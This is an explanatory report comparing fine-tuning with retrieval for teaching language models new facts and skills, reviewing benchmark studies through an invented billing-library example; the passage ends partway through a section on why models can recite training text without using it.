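# Fine-tuning versus retrieval for adding new facts and new skills to language models

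## What do fine-tuning and retrieval change, and how does a fact differ from a skill?

A large language model is a program that predicts text using billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers set these weights by training the model on a very large body of writing and code, a process called pretraining. Pretraining stops at some date, so the weights don't reflect anything published later or anything a company kept private. Developers commonly add such material in two ways. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller dataset, which changes its weights. Retrieval leaves the weights unchanged. When a question arrives, a program searches a store of documents and places the best matches in the prompt, the text that the model receives as input. The full system of store, search and model is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

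The usual advice is to use retrieval for facts and fine-tuning for behaviour. Whether this is right depends on what each method does to a model and how clearly facts can be separated from skills.

### An invented library

Suppose a company sells a billing library, a package of functions that other programmers call from their own code. The functions and the rules for calling them form the library's application programming interface (API). In the old version, `send_invoice(customer, amount)` bills a customer. In the new version, the company renames the function `issue_invoice` and adds a required third argument, `currency`, which takes a three-letter code such as "EUR". A model whose training ended before the new version was released will probably write the old call, and the program will crash.

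### What a training step does to the weights

The company could fine-tune the model on its release notes as they stand. This is continued pretraining, or unsupervised fine-tuning: training on plain text by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). Say the notes contain the sentence "To bill a customer, call issue_invoice". After the word "call", the old model might give "send" a probability of 0.9 and "issue" a probability of 0.001; the figures are invented. The loss for that token is the negative logarithm of the probability of the right continuation, here −ln(0.001), or about 6.9. The training program then works out how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

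w_new = w_old − η × ∂L/∂w

Here w is a weight, L is the loss and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. After one step the probability of "issue" might be 0.002, and it takes many more steps to overtake "send". The procedure changes weights that are also used for tasks unrelated to invoices, rather than finding and overwriting an entry for the old name. If the side effects accumulate until the model loses earlier knowledge or abilities, the result is called catastrophic forgetting. Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023) note in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* that, because of this risk, continued pretraining usually needs a much lower learning rate than the original training.

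Supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of update but trains on pairs of a prompt and the desired answer. One pair might match the request "Bill customer 17 for 40 euros" with the line `issue_invoice(17, 40, currency="EUR")`. Someone has to write or generate these pairs, whereas the release notes already exist.

Either kind of training can update all the weights or use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. Where a layer of the model multiplies its input by a matrix W, the adapted layer multiplies it by W + sBA, where B and A are the added matrices and s is a fixed scaling factor. If W is 4,096 × 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a B of 4,096 × 64 and an A of 64 × 4,096 together hold about half a million. The dimension they share, 64, is the rank. In *NovelAPIBench*, a benchmark of coding tasks on real functions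 that were new or had changed, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained LoRA matrices of this rank in every layer of a model with 7 billion weights. Many experiments comparing fine-tuning with retrieval use LoRA, so their results strictly apply only to LoRA.

### What a search step does to the prompt

For retrieval, the company splits its documentation into passages. A separate network, the embedding model, turns each passage into a list of numbers (an embedding), so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When a programmer asks how to bill a customer in euros, the embedding model converts the question into a list too. The search program multiplies this list with each passage's list entry by entry, adds up the products, and keeps the few passages with the highest totals. The passages b and the question q, joined end to end, become the new prompt, which Ovadia and colleagues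 write as q̃ = b ∥ q. If the search has worked, the prompt contains `issue_invoice(customer, amount, currency)`, and the model can copy the function's name from it.

Retrieved text affects only the request it is added to. If the company renames the function again, it can edit a page of documentation, whereas fine-tuning would need another training run. Retrieval can fail at the search step, which selects passages by their similarity to the query. A programmer who asks why `send_invoice` crashes may well get passages from the old manual, which uses that name throughout, and the prompt then contains evidence for the wrong call.

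Retrieval is one form of in-context learning, in which a model uses instructions or examples in the prompt without any change to its weights. Pasting the release notes into the prompt by hand is another. Experimenters call this condition oracle context. They put the right material in the prompt themselves, so search cannot fail.

In a closed-book test, by contrast, the model answers from its weights alone. This measures how much fine-tuning has put into the weights and can also check that the material was new to the model. Liu and colleagues let each model try every candidate task three times without documentation and kept the task only if all three attempts failed. *From Crawled to Published* (2025) applies the same logic to the BrowseComp+ question set. Closed-book accuracy there was near zero, so correct answers have to come from retrieved text rather than recall or guessing.

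### Facts and skills

A fact is information that can be stated and checked, such as a date or a function's argument list. Ovadia and colleagues consider a model to know a fact if it answers questions about the fact accurately and consistently and can tell true statements about it from false ones. They score a model by the share of multiple-choice questions it gets right, and credit it with some knowledge only if it scores above 1/L, where L is the number of options. This is the score expected from guessing, or 25% with four options. They acknowledge that a model that reasons well can beat that figure by making educated guesses.

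A skill is the ability to carry out a kind of task on new inputs, so testing it means having the model do the task. Reciting a function's argument list is not enough. For code, the standard measure is pass@1, the share of tasks the model solves on its first attempt, judged by running the code. Liu and colleagues use a strict version in which the program must run without error, call the target function, and reproduce the calls that a reference solution makes to it. A program that gets the right result without calling the new function therefore fails.

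Suppose a user asks for code that bills every customer whose payment is late, each in their own currency. The code has to contain the new name and the new argument, which are both facts. It also has to compare dates, loop over the right customers and fetch each currency from the customer's record, none of which the release notes cover. The error labels in *NovelAPIBench* separate these cases fairly well. Calling `send_invoice` is an API selection error. Leaving out `currency`, or inventing an argument named `currency_code`, is a parameter error. The invented argument is also a small hallucination, a fluent answer that is false or unsupported. A correct call that bills the wrong customers is a logic error.

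Most practical skills contain facts in this way, and those facts are necessary but not sufficient. On 1,670 tasks, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open coding model, solved 0.8% without documentation. With everything about the target function in the prompt, it solved 86.0% of the easy tasks, 66.9% of the medium ones and 44.4% of the hard ones. The documentation was complete at every level, but the harder tasks required the model to fit the call into more surrounding code. The documentation also included usage examples, so it already demonstrated part of the skill. Asking a model a question and having it do a task remain different tests even where the material overlaps, though *From Style to Facts* (Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab, 2025) calls the split between customising a model for a task and giving it knowledge "a distinction without a difference".

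### The accuracy of a retrieval system

Search either finds the right text for a question or misses it. The accuracy of the whole system is therefore a weighted average:

accuracy = r × a_hit + (1 − r) × a_miss

The term r is the share of questions for which search finds the right text, a_hit is the model's accuracy on those questions, and a_miss is its accuracy on the rest. *Unraveling and Mitigating Retriever Inconsistencies in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2024) splits the probability of a wrong answer the same way. Suppose programmers ask 100 questions about the billing library, search finds the right passage for 80, and the model correctly answers 90% of those and 10% of the others. The system gets 72 + 2 = 74 right. Raising r to 0.9 would bring the total to 82, while raising a_hit to 0.95 instead would bring it to 78.

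Oracle context sets r to 1, so its accuracy is an estimate of a_hit. The estimate is usually too high, because real search results include other passages and may hold only part of what the model needs. Liu and colleagues counted a hit whenever at least one of the top five passages came from the target function's documentation. By that measure, r was 77.4% and accuracy on misses was at most 1.9%. The system solved 51.0% of the tasks overall, so the formula gives an a_hit of about 65 to 66%, compared with 71.4% for oracle context over the full set of tasks.

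a_miss can be higher or lower than closed-book accuracy. Irrelevant passages can mislead a model that would have answered correctly without them, while incomplete ones can help. *From Crawled to Published* describes correct answers after incomplete retrieval. In 70% of these cases, a retrieved passage happened to contain the right company's name, and the rest were lucky guesses. *Quantifying Memorization and Parametric Response Rates in Retrieval-Augmented Vision-Language Models* (2025) calls a_miss the Unsupported Correctness Rate.

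*Decide Then Retrieve* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2026) simplifies by setting a_miss to zero, so retrieval is worth using only if r × a_hit exceeds closed-book accuracy. In the paper's tests, adding the top three passages to the prompt raised Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's average accuracy over five question sets from 31.87% to 38.83%, counting only answers that matched a reference exactly. On one of the five, WebQuestions, accuracy fell from 25.39% to 22.93%. A looser measure of word overlap rose slightly on the same questions, so some of the fall may be due to phrasing.

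The old model's closed-book accuracy on the billing library is close to zero, so almost any working search beats it. The important comparison is with the fine-tuned model's closed-book accuracy, which does not depend on r.

### The rule of thumb

The advice to "fine-tune for behaviour, retrieve for facts" has circulated in several wordings since 2023. In April of that year, the programmer Simon Willison quoted Ted Sanders of OpenAI, who recommended fine-tuning for specialised tasks and styles but considered it less reliable for recalling facts. Albon's *Fine Tuning Vs. Training* reposted a longer extract, in which Sanders compares fine-tuning to studying for an exam a week away, and a prompt to taking the exam with open notes. The bluntest version is the title of a 2023 blog post by Kadous and Hakhamaneshi for the software company Anyscale, *Fine tuning is for form, not facts*.

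OpenAI's *Optimizing LLM Accuracy*, an undated guide from the period of GPT-4, contains the fullest statement. Developers should work on the context when the model lacks knowledge, when its knowledge is out of date or when the task needs private information. They should work on the model itself when format, tone or reasoning is inconsistent. The guide describes the methods as "additive, not exclusive" and illustrates them with the correction of Icelandic sentences, scored by BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference text that runs from 0 to 100:

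| Set-up | BLEU |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, instructions only | 62 |
| GPT-4, three examples in the prompt | 70 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned on 1,000 examples | 78 |
| GPT-4, fine-tuned on 1,000 examples | 87 |
| The same fine-tuned GPT-4, with retrieval added | 83 |

OpenAI attributes the last drop to noise from context that the model did not need, which may be right. But the retrieval store contained more corrected sentences and no facts, so the example supports only the part of the rule about behaviour.

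OpenAI has since begun to close the fine-tuning service the advice covered. Its *Model optimization* still recommends supervised fine-tuning for classification, for output in a specific format and for correcting failures to follow instructions, but it also carries a notice that the fine-tuning platform is winding down. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations new to fine-tuning lost access on May 7, 2026, and existing customers cannot start new training jobs from January 6, 2027. Microsoft extended fine-tuning of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini for its current customers. Developers can still train open models, whose weights are free to download, and most of the comparative experiments use those models.

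The rule is less clear when applied to the billing library. Hamel, in *Is Fine-Tuning Still Valuable?*, assigns "syntax, style and rules" to fine-tuning and up-to-date facts to retrieval. A new argument list is arguably both syntax and an up-to-date fact. *When to fine tune and when not to* suggests fine-tuning for a customer service chatbot that makes the right API call 95% of the time and needs to reach 99%, so it treats the choice of a function as behaviour.

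Two testable predictions follow from the rule. For facts, a model that can search a set of documents should answer more questions correctly than the same model fine-tuned on those documents. For skills, a fine-tuned model should complete more new tasks than the original model given instructions, documentation or examples in its prompt. The predictions are independent, and retrieval could do better on both.

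## Which method works better for adding new facts?

As predicted, retrieval beats fine-tuning for adding facts in most experiments, and it beats continued pretraining by a wide margin. In two studies from 2026, however, models fine-tuned on questions and answers did better than models with retrieval. Part of their lead probably comes from practice at answering questions.

### Articles in the weights or in the prompt

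Later papers usually start from the experiment by Ovadia and colleagues. They gave three open models of about 7 billion weights each (Mistral-7B, Llama2-7B and Orca2-7B) the same Wikipedia text in two ways, continued pretraining and retrieval. For continued pretraining, they split the text into 256-token chunks and trained each model on them for up to five passes. For retrieval, they placed up to five chunks in the prompt. They tested the models on multiple-choice questions. Instead of having the model write an answer, they appended each option to the question and counted the one to which the model assigned the highest probability as its choice.

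Some of the questions were on subjects covered in the models' pretraining data. They came from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam, and covered anatomy, astronomy, college biology, college chemistry and prehistory. Ovadia and colleagues tested the models with and without five worked examples in the prompt, which gave 30 combinations of subject, model and prompt. Average accuracy was 54.0% for the original models, 55.4% after fine-tuning by continued pretraining and 60.1% with retrieval. Retrieval beat fine-tuning in 28 of the 30 combinations. The exceptions were Llama2-7B on astronomy and chemistry without examples, where fine-tuning was ahead by one or two percentage points.

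The other questions tested new facts about events in the United States between August and November 2023, after the training data of all three models ended. GPT-4 wrote four questions about each chunk of Wikipedia text and picked the two most specific. After a manual check, 910 questions remained, each with four answer options.

| Accuracy on recent events (%) | Mistral-7B | Llama2-7B | Orca2-7B |
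|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.1 | 35.3 | 45.6 |
| Continued pretraining on the articles | 50.4 | 21.9 | 51.1 |
| Continued pretraining with ten paraphrases of each chunk | 58.8 | 39.2 | 56.6 |
| Retrieval | 87.5 | 58.5 | 87.6 |
| Retrieval after pretraining on the articles | 81.0 | 32.6 | 82.0 |
| Retrieval after pretraining with paraphrases | 83.0 | 52.0 | 82.6 |

The original models scored well above the 25% expected from random guessing on questions about events they can't have read about, presumably by making educated guesses. Training on the articles raised Mistral-7B's accuracy by 2.3 points and Orca2-7B's by 5.5, while retrieval raised them by 39 and 42. Llama2-7B got worse with training and fell below 25%. Adding paraphrases of the articles to the training data helped all three models, and accuracy kept rising as Ovadia and colleagues added more (the next section discusses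 why). Even so, the best fine-tuned model only just matched the worst model with retrieval.

Combining fine-tuning with retrieval was worse than retrieval alone for every model on the recent events. Llama2-7B dropped from 58.5% to 32.6%, so training on the articles seems to have damaged its ability to use text in the prompt. On the MMLU subjects, the combination was sometimes slightly better than retrieval alone and sometimes worse.

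Ovadia and colleagues suspect that catastrophic forgetting held the fine-tuned models back. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) suggests that forgetting is avoidable. Llama-3.2-3B's scores on questions about events before its cutoff stayed the same, even after three successive rounds of continued pretraining on six months of text each. But training produced only a small gain on questions about events after the cutoff, raising macro F1 from 0.484 to 0.540. Macro F1 balances wrong answers against missed ones and has a maximum of 1.

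### Obscure facts and imperfect search

A company's internal terms and products are usually less well documented than American news. Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2024) studied a closer case in *Fine Tuning vs. Retrieval Augmented Generation for Less Popular Knowledge*. They tested twelve models with 80 million to 11.3 billion weights on three sets of 14,000 to 17,300 questions each. Many of the questions were about people, places and works that few people look up on Wikipedia, such as "In what city was Lisa Miller born?" The models had to write an answer, and a program marked it correct if it contained the reference answer.

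Soudani and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning. A separate model, Zephyr, wrote questions and short answers from the summary at the top of each Wikipedia page, and the researchers trained the twelve models on these pairs with QLoRA, a version of LoRA that needs less memory. The training material therefore resembled the test, unlike the articles that Ovadia and colleagues used. For retrieval, Soudani and colleagues began with oracle context, putting the same summary into the prompt.

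Retrieval won for all twelve models on all three question sets. On PopQA, one of the three, the results for some of the decoder-only models (the usual design for chatbots) were:

| Accuracy on PopQA (%) | StableLM2 (1.6B) | Mistral (7B) | Llama3 (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, closed-book | 17.0 | 21.5 | 32.5 |
| Fine-tuned, closed-book | 21.8 | 30.7 | 32.8 |
| Original model, right summary in the prompt | 76.1 | 80.3 | 81.3 |
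| Original model, top search result in the prompt | 55.7 | 60.1 | 61.5 |

The last row uses a real search program, DPR, which compares embeddings. It ranked the right summary first for only 59.4% of the questions, which lowered each of these models' scores by about 20 points. BM25, an older method that matches keywords, ranked the right summary first for 40.1%, and Llama3 scored 51.3% with it. Search quality matters a great deal, but retrieval with BM25 still beat fine-tuning by almost 19 points.

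When search misses, Llama3 seems to answer about as well as it does without retrieval. If it answers 81.3% of the questions correctly when search succeeds, as it did with oracle context, then by the weighted average from the previous section it must answer about 32% of the others correctly to reach 61.5% overall. Its closed-book score is also about 32%. This is a rough estimate, since a passage other than the summary can contain the answer. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), a review in which retrieval is the default for company documents, warns that a model given the wrong passage will faithfully quote it, but if Llama3 always did so, its accuracy on misses would be close to zero. Soudani and colleagues do find signs that models fall back on their own knowledge for well-known entities. For obscure facts, models have no such knowledge to fall back on, so a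 missed document usually means a wrong answer.

Search worked better for obscure entities than for popular ones, probably because fewer other pages mention the obscure ones. Retrieval therefore helps most with facts that the model's weights are least likely to contain.

Placing more passages in the prompt makes retrieval less likely to miss the right document, but it improves accuracy only up to a point. With three passages, the right summary was present for 80.9% of the PopQA questions, and Llama3's accuracy rose to 66.7%. With five, it was present for 87.6%, but Llama3 gained only about one more point and Mistral none. So the models sometimes failed to use an answer that was in the prompt. To test this, Soudani and colleagues repeated the most relevant sentence from the three passages at the top of the prompt. Although this added no information, it raised StableLM2's accuracy on another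 question set from 63.5% to 66.0% and Mistral's from 66.9% to 68.5%. Llama3 gained about half a point.

Fine-tuning before retrieval helped most of the small models in this study. Among the five models with 7 billion weights or more, it lowered accuracy in ten of fifteen comparisons, though often only slightly. The training method mattered much more. When Soudani and colleagues updated all the weights of StableLM2 instead of using QLoRA, its closed-book accuracy on PopQA rose slightly further, to 25.7%, but its accuracy with the right summary in the prompt fell from 76.1% to 32.5%.

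### Repeating an answer and using it

These experiments used small open models, and a larger commercial model might learn facts more easily. *FineTuneBench* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested the fine-tuning services that OpenAI and Google sold at the time, using GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Customers uploaded pairs of questions and answers, and the companies trained their models on them without revealing much about the method.

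Two of their datasets contained new facts: 50 news items from September 2024, and 150 details about 25 invented people, such as their weight and occupation. The other two contained updates to things the models already knew. One had 50 changes to medical guidelines, and the other had 50 made-up name changes in scikit-learn, a popular programming library, such as `LogisticRegressionCV` becoming `CrossValidatedLogisticRegression`. After training, Wu and colleagues asked each model the training questions again, then different questions about the same facts. GPT-4o judged whether the answers were right.

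| Correct answers after fine-tuning (%) | GPT-4o mini | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, training questions | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| News, reworded | 98 | 66 | 56 |
| Invented people, training questions | 100 | 99 | 91 |
| Invented people, reworded | 89 | 35 | 19 |
| Medical guidelines, training questions | 96 | 60 | 72 |
| Medical guidelines, applied to a patient | 54 | 36 | 30 |
| Renamed functions, training questions | 100 | 100 | 94 |
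| Renamed functions, used in code | 18 | 6 | 6 |

The OpenAI models could repeat nearly everything except the medical guidelines, but often could not answer when the question changed. The fine-tuned GPT-4o correctly gave 103 degrees when asked for the temperature at the first pitch at Dodger Stadium on September 8, 2024, but gave 93 when the question was reworded. It also gave 103 degrees when the year in the question was 2025, which was then in the future. Across the news dataset, the three OpenAI models handled such impossible dates properly only 4% to 10% of the time.

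The renamed functions are a small-scale version of the billing library's problem. If a company fine-tuned GPT-4o on "what is the new name of `send_invoice`?", the model might well answer that question correctly but still use the old name when writing code.

Wu and colleagues report average accuracy of 37% on changed questions about new facts and 19% on changed questions about updated ones. Both averages include the Gemini models, which learned almost nothing and correctly answered at most 6% of the training questions on new facts. Without them, the averages are about 60% and 25%. Wu and colleagues suggest that updates are harder because the model has to displace an old fact as well as learn a new one. That is plausible, but the tests for updates were also harder. The average for new facts covers only reworded questions, whereas the tests for updates required the model to decide how to treat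 a patient or write a line of code.

The models also did poorly when the researchers asked them to use the new facts. On questions such as whether an invented person weighed more than 150 pounds, fine-tuning raised GPT-4o mini's score from 38% to 45% and GPT-4o's from 57% to 61%, but GPT-3.5 Turbo's fell from 63% to 54%. There was also no reliable gain on questions that compared two invented people. The difference between new and updated facts may therefore be largely a difference between recalling a fact and applying it.

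*FineTuneBench* did not test retrieval, so it shows a weakness of fine-tuning but not that retrieval would have done better. Wu and colleagues changed only the number of passes over the data and left the services' other settings at their defaults. They reported the best result among the training lengths they tried, which if anything makes fine-tuning look better than it is.

### Two cases where fine-tuning won

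*Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (Yang, Song and colleagues, January 2026) compares continued pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and retrieval on multi-hop questions, which require a model to combine several facts. The experiment used Mistral-7B, Llama2-7B and a version of Llama2-7B trained to follow instructions. One dataset, QASC, contains science questions with eight options each. The other, 2024 Events, contains over 10,000 questions with four options each, which GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 wrote from Wikipedia's accounts of events in the United States that year. None of the three models had seen this material.

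| Accuracy on 2024 Events (%) | Mistral-7B | Llama2-7B | Llama2-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 27.6 | 27.8 | 32.6 |
| Continued pretraining | 32.0 | 32.9 | 39.2 |
| Retrieval | 65.4 | 67.2 | 75.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 81.3 | 83.2 | 88.4 |

Supervised fine-tuning scored highest on 2024 Events for all three models, with retrieval second and continued pretraining far behind. The order was the same on QASC, where Yang and colleagues reported results separately for seven fields of science. Supervised fine-tuning scored between 78.3% and 87.4%, and retrieval between 59.5% and 75.9%. Continued pretraining scored between 34.3% and 44.9%, about the same as the original models.

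Taken at face value, this contradicts the usual advice, but Yang and colleagues warn that supervised fine-tuning can mix learning facts with learning the task. A model trained on thousands of multiple-choice questions learns what the answers should look like, and it may also learn shortcuts. For instance, if the correct option tends to be longer or more detailed than the others, the model can learn to choose such options and score well without having learned anything about the events in the questions.

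The design makes this hard to rule out. Yang and colleagues trained on questions written by DeepSeek-R1 and tested on questions written by GPT-4, which should at least weaken any shortcut that depends on one writer's style. But both sets came from the same passages, so the training questions may have supplied many of the facts in the test. That is legitimate if the aim is to teach those facts, but it leaves open how much of the gain came from them. The fine-tuned models also had a classification head, an added output layer that scores each option. The other models had to assign a high probability to the right letter, which a model not trained to answer in letters can do badly even when it has the relevant knowledge. The retrieval prompts included three worked examples, but this is very little practice by comparison.

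The QASC results also suggest that practice mattered. The test questions were about general science, and other science questions are unlikely to have supplied most of the answers. Yet supervised fine-tuning raised accuracy by at least 40 points for every model in every field. On 2024 Events, where the facts were new, the gain was about 55 points. The study did not separate the effect of practice from that of learning new facts, which would require training a model on questions about other events in the same format and measuring how much of the gain remained.

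In *Synthetic Mixed Training*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to answer questions about 265 long texts, mostly stories, from a reading test called QuALITY, without having the texts in the prompt. A larger model rewrote the texts many times and wrote questions with explained answers. When the rewritten stories were mixed with questions from an unrelated medical dataset, the model learned more from a given amount of story text than it did from stories alone. The medical questions could not have taught it anything about the stories, so they must have taught it something about answering questions. Questions about the stories themselves worked better still, so at least in this model, it helps both to practice answering and to practice on the material being learned.

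The main result of the same paper is the best evidence so far that fine-tuning can match retrieval for facts. Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on equal amounts of rewritten text and questions, scored 67.0% on QuALITY. This was a relative improvement of 2.6% over the same model with retrieval, which implies that retrieval scored about 65.3%. A refined version, in which each rewritten text focuses on a particular question, increased the relative lead to 4.4%. Han and colleagues then tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on QuALITY, medical records and financial reports. Fine-tuning did better than retrieval in five of the six cases, all except Qwen3 8B on the financial reports. Adding retrieval to the fine-tuned models improved on retrieval alone by 9.1% on average, whereas Ovadia and colleagues saw losses.

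This took a lot of text. A model with 70 billion weights wrote 700 million tokens of training data for QuALITY, about 400 times the length of the original documents. The older methods that Han and colleagues tested stayed 4.6% behind retrieval even at large scale. In *SPA*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) also found that accuracy rose with the amount of text. Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 58.2% of the questions about 200 Wikipedia passages after training on five rewritten versions of each passage, and 70.7% after training on 27. They present their method as a complement to retrieval, not a replacement. Having to generate and train on hundreds of versions of the manual after each change would be a serious drawback for a library whose functions change every few months.

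### How fair are the comparisons?

Continued pretraining has the most obvious handicap, because it trains a model to continue articles but the test requires it to answer questions. Retrieval has less of this problem because the prompt contains the relevant sentence along with the question. The poor results of continued pretraining in the experiments by Ovadia and by Yang therefore apply to only one form of training material, and don't establish that weights are a bad place to store facts. The handicap may have been larger in the study by Yang and colleagues, where the training settings cut every sequence off at 300 tokens but the event articles came in chunks of 1,000. If the limit applied to those chunks, training left out most of the text.

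Soudani and colleagues removed much of this mismatch by training on questions, and retrieval still did much better. But the answers in their training data were only a few words long. Han and colleagues found that training on bare answers led to poor accuracy, while training on answers with a short explanation worked much better. A stronger form of supervised fine-tuning might therefore have narrowed the gap on obscure facts, but for Llama3 that gap was almost 50 points with oracle context and almost 30 with real search.

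Ovadia and colleagues' tests also gave retrieval two unfair advantages. They wrote each question about recent events from a single chunk of text, and made sure it could be understood without the chunk. Such a question usually names the event, which makes the right chunk easy to find, and they acknowledge that this one-to-one match favours retrieval. For the MMLU subjects, they reported the retrieval score from the best of five settings for the number of chunks in the prompt, but found no rule for choosing that number in advance. On chemistry, Llama2-7B with five worked examples scored 37% without retrieval, 38% with five chunks and 28% with one, so a developer who chose one chunk would have made the model less accurate.

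Real questions often need more than one document, and none of these tests covers that case properly. Even the multi-hop questions in 2024 Events each came from one chunk of 200 tokens, so a single good search result could contain everything needed. When the facts are spread across documents, search is more likely to miss one. If it finds each document 81% of the time, as DPR did for PopQA with three passages, and each search succeeds or fails independently, it finds both of two documents 66% of the time and all of three documents 53% of the time. *Generation-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists related problems with private and fast-changing material. Splitting documents into chunks separates pieces of evidence that belong together, the top results may not cover the question, and the prompt has limited space for multiple passages.

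Han and colleagues' trained model beat ordinary retrieval by less than two percentage points on QuALITY, a lead that a better search program could easily reverse. In experiments by Soudani and colleagues, replacing BM25 with DPR raised Llama3's score on PopQA by ten points.

The scoring raises further doubts. A multiple-choice test asks the model to recognise an answer, while most users want it to produce one. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports that recall and recognition emerge at different points in training, so a fine-tuned model might have one without the other. Written answers avoid this problem but are harder to mark. In *Investigating the performance of Retrieval-Augmented Generation and fine-tuning*, Lakatos, Pollner and colleagues (2024) measured how closely answers resembled a reference text. On average, retrieval did 15% better than fine-tuning on BLEU, 16% better on ROUGE, a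 similar measure, and 53% better on a comparison of sentence embeddings. Fine-tuning did 8% better on METEOR, which also considers word order. Lakatos and colleagues interpreted the overall result as showing that retrieval is better at avoiding hallucination, but an answer with the wrong date can resemble the reference almost perfectly. The reference answers also came from the same collection of sentences that the retrieval system searched, which rewards copying. In addition, they tested retrieval with only one model, LLaMA-2-7B, but fine-tuned four.

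The largest gap in the evidence concerns model size, because the direct comparisons stop at 14 billion weights. Han and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of four sizes and estimated how much training text each would need for fine-tuning to match retrieval on QuALITY. The estimate was 813 times the length of the original documents for the model with 1.7 billion weights and 102 times for the one with 14 billion. If that trend continued, larger models would need much less text. But the training runs stopped at about 50 times the original length, so both figures are extrapolations. The results in *FineTuneBench* don't support the trend either, since GPT-4o mini handled reworded questions far better than GPT-4o, though OpenAI's default settings may have suited the smaller model better. *FineTuneBench* also never tested GPT-4o on the same questions with the news articles in its prompt.

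## Why does training on a text often fail to teach its facts, and what helps?

Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Pro to adopt a tone and, separately, to learn new facts, and only the first worked well. After the model was trained on examples of a particular tone, an evaluator correctly identified the tone of its replies 96.3% of the time. After training on 259 Wikipedia articles about weather and sport in 2024, the model correctly answered only 11% of the questions about them. The low score fits the poor results of continued pretraining in the previous section.

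To teach tone, Zhao and colleagues rewrote the chatbot's side of 1,500 short user-chatbot exchanges in ten tones, including formal, sarcastic, melancholic and sycophantic. They trained separate models on 200,000 characters of each tone, roughly 500 to 700 exchanges, and gave all of them the same unseen prompts. They then had another Gemini model match ten replies to the ten tones. Random matching would get one in ten right on average. To teach facts, they trained on the full text of the articles and asked questions such as what heat index Iba, in the Philippines, recorded on April 28, 2024. Both experiments used LoRA and 40 passes over the data.

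These results seem to fit the rule of thumb, but the two experiments differ in several ways. Zhao and colleagues estimate that a tone amounts to about five bits of information, while the articles contain hundreds of facts, many of them numbers. The tone models were also trained on exchanges just like those in the test, while the other models were trained on long articles and then tested with an exam.

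### Five variables

To separate these differences, Zhao and colleagues trained nearly 700 versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash, and gave each six kinds of test.

| What varied | Values | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Number of facts | 20, 200 or 4,000 | Fell as the number rose, roughly as a power law |
| Content | Numbers, categories or emotions | Lowest for numbers |
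| Training format | Questions and answers, longer conversations, role-play, reasoning problems or Wikipedia-style articles | Questions and answers nearly always best or close to it, articles among the worst |
| Test format | Direct or casual questions, role-play, completing an article or reasoning | Highest when the test resembled the training, low for reasoning throughout |
| Subject | Real things, invented things or the model's own persona | Little difference |

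Each fact had about 10,000 characters of training text in every format, so the articles did not simply provide less text. The test included only questions that the model could answer with the relevant information in its prompt. The decline with the number of facts is less certain than the other results, because only the smallest experiments were repeated with different random seeds.

Training on questions and answers helps partly because it gives the model practice for the test, but that doesn't explain the whole effect. Models trained this way did better than models trained on articles even when the test was to fill in a blank in a Wikipedia-style article. Zhao and colleagues have no firm explanation for this, and they can't explain why numbers are hard to learn. The models' wrong answers were usually about the right size, such as 912 donors to a campaign instead of 578, so the models had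 learned what kind of number to give but not the correct number.

These results suggest that a single renamed function in the billing library is a good candidate for fine-tuning if the company writes questions and answers about it, because the new name is one fact and not a number. A complete manual, with thousands of argument lists, default values and size limits, has nearly every feature that lowered accuracy.

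### A difference of degree or of kind

Zhao and colleagues conclude that teaching facts and customising a model differ in these variables, not in kind. They argue that writing in British English is close to writing as if one were British, which is close to playing the part of an athlete who competes for England, which is close to behaving as though England had won the 2025 World Cup. The series begins with a style and ends with a fact, and it is hard to say where one becomes the other.

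Their data support one part of this well. Facts about a persona were no easier to teach than facts about the world, though they should have been if models learned about themselves more easily. But these were still facts rather than style. For example, one persona, a park ranger called Leif, was familiar with 750 miles of hiking trails in Yosemite. The closest thing to style in the main experiment was emotional content, such as Leif's enthusiasm for the park, and models learned this at least as easily as categorical facts.

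The experiment does not change the tone task into the Wikipedia task one variable at a time, so it doesn't show how much of the 85-point gap each variable explains. It also leaves out most of what this report calls skills. Gemini could presumably already write sarcastically when asked, so fine-tuning only had to make sarcasm the default. Teaching a model something it can't yet do, such as writing working programs with an unfamiliar library, may work differently. The claim that there is no difference in kind is therefore plausible for tone and persona but untested for harder skills.

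### Text that a model can recite but not use

Training can lower a model's loss on an article to almost zero and still leave it unable to answer most questions about the article. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners* by training Llama-2 7B on the opening sections of Wikipedia articles about 256 films from 2023. After repeated passes, the model's perplexity on this text, which is the exponential of the average loss per token, fell to 1. At that level the loss is zero, and the model gives every token a probability of 1 and can in effect recite the text from start to finish. It still gave the exact answer to only 27.6% of the questions about the articles, compared with 9.5% before training and 72.2% for the original model with the right article in its prompt.

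The article on the film *Oppenheimer* in their dataset suggests why. The sentence "Editing was handled by Jennifer Lame" appears well after the film's title and doesn't repeat it. Training raises the probability of "Jennifer Lame" after that sentence opening and the particular paragraphs that precede it, but a user who asks who edited *Oppenheimer* supplies neither. The model can lower its loss by predicting the name from the surrounding text, without connecting it directly to the film.

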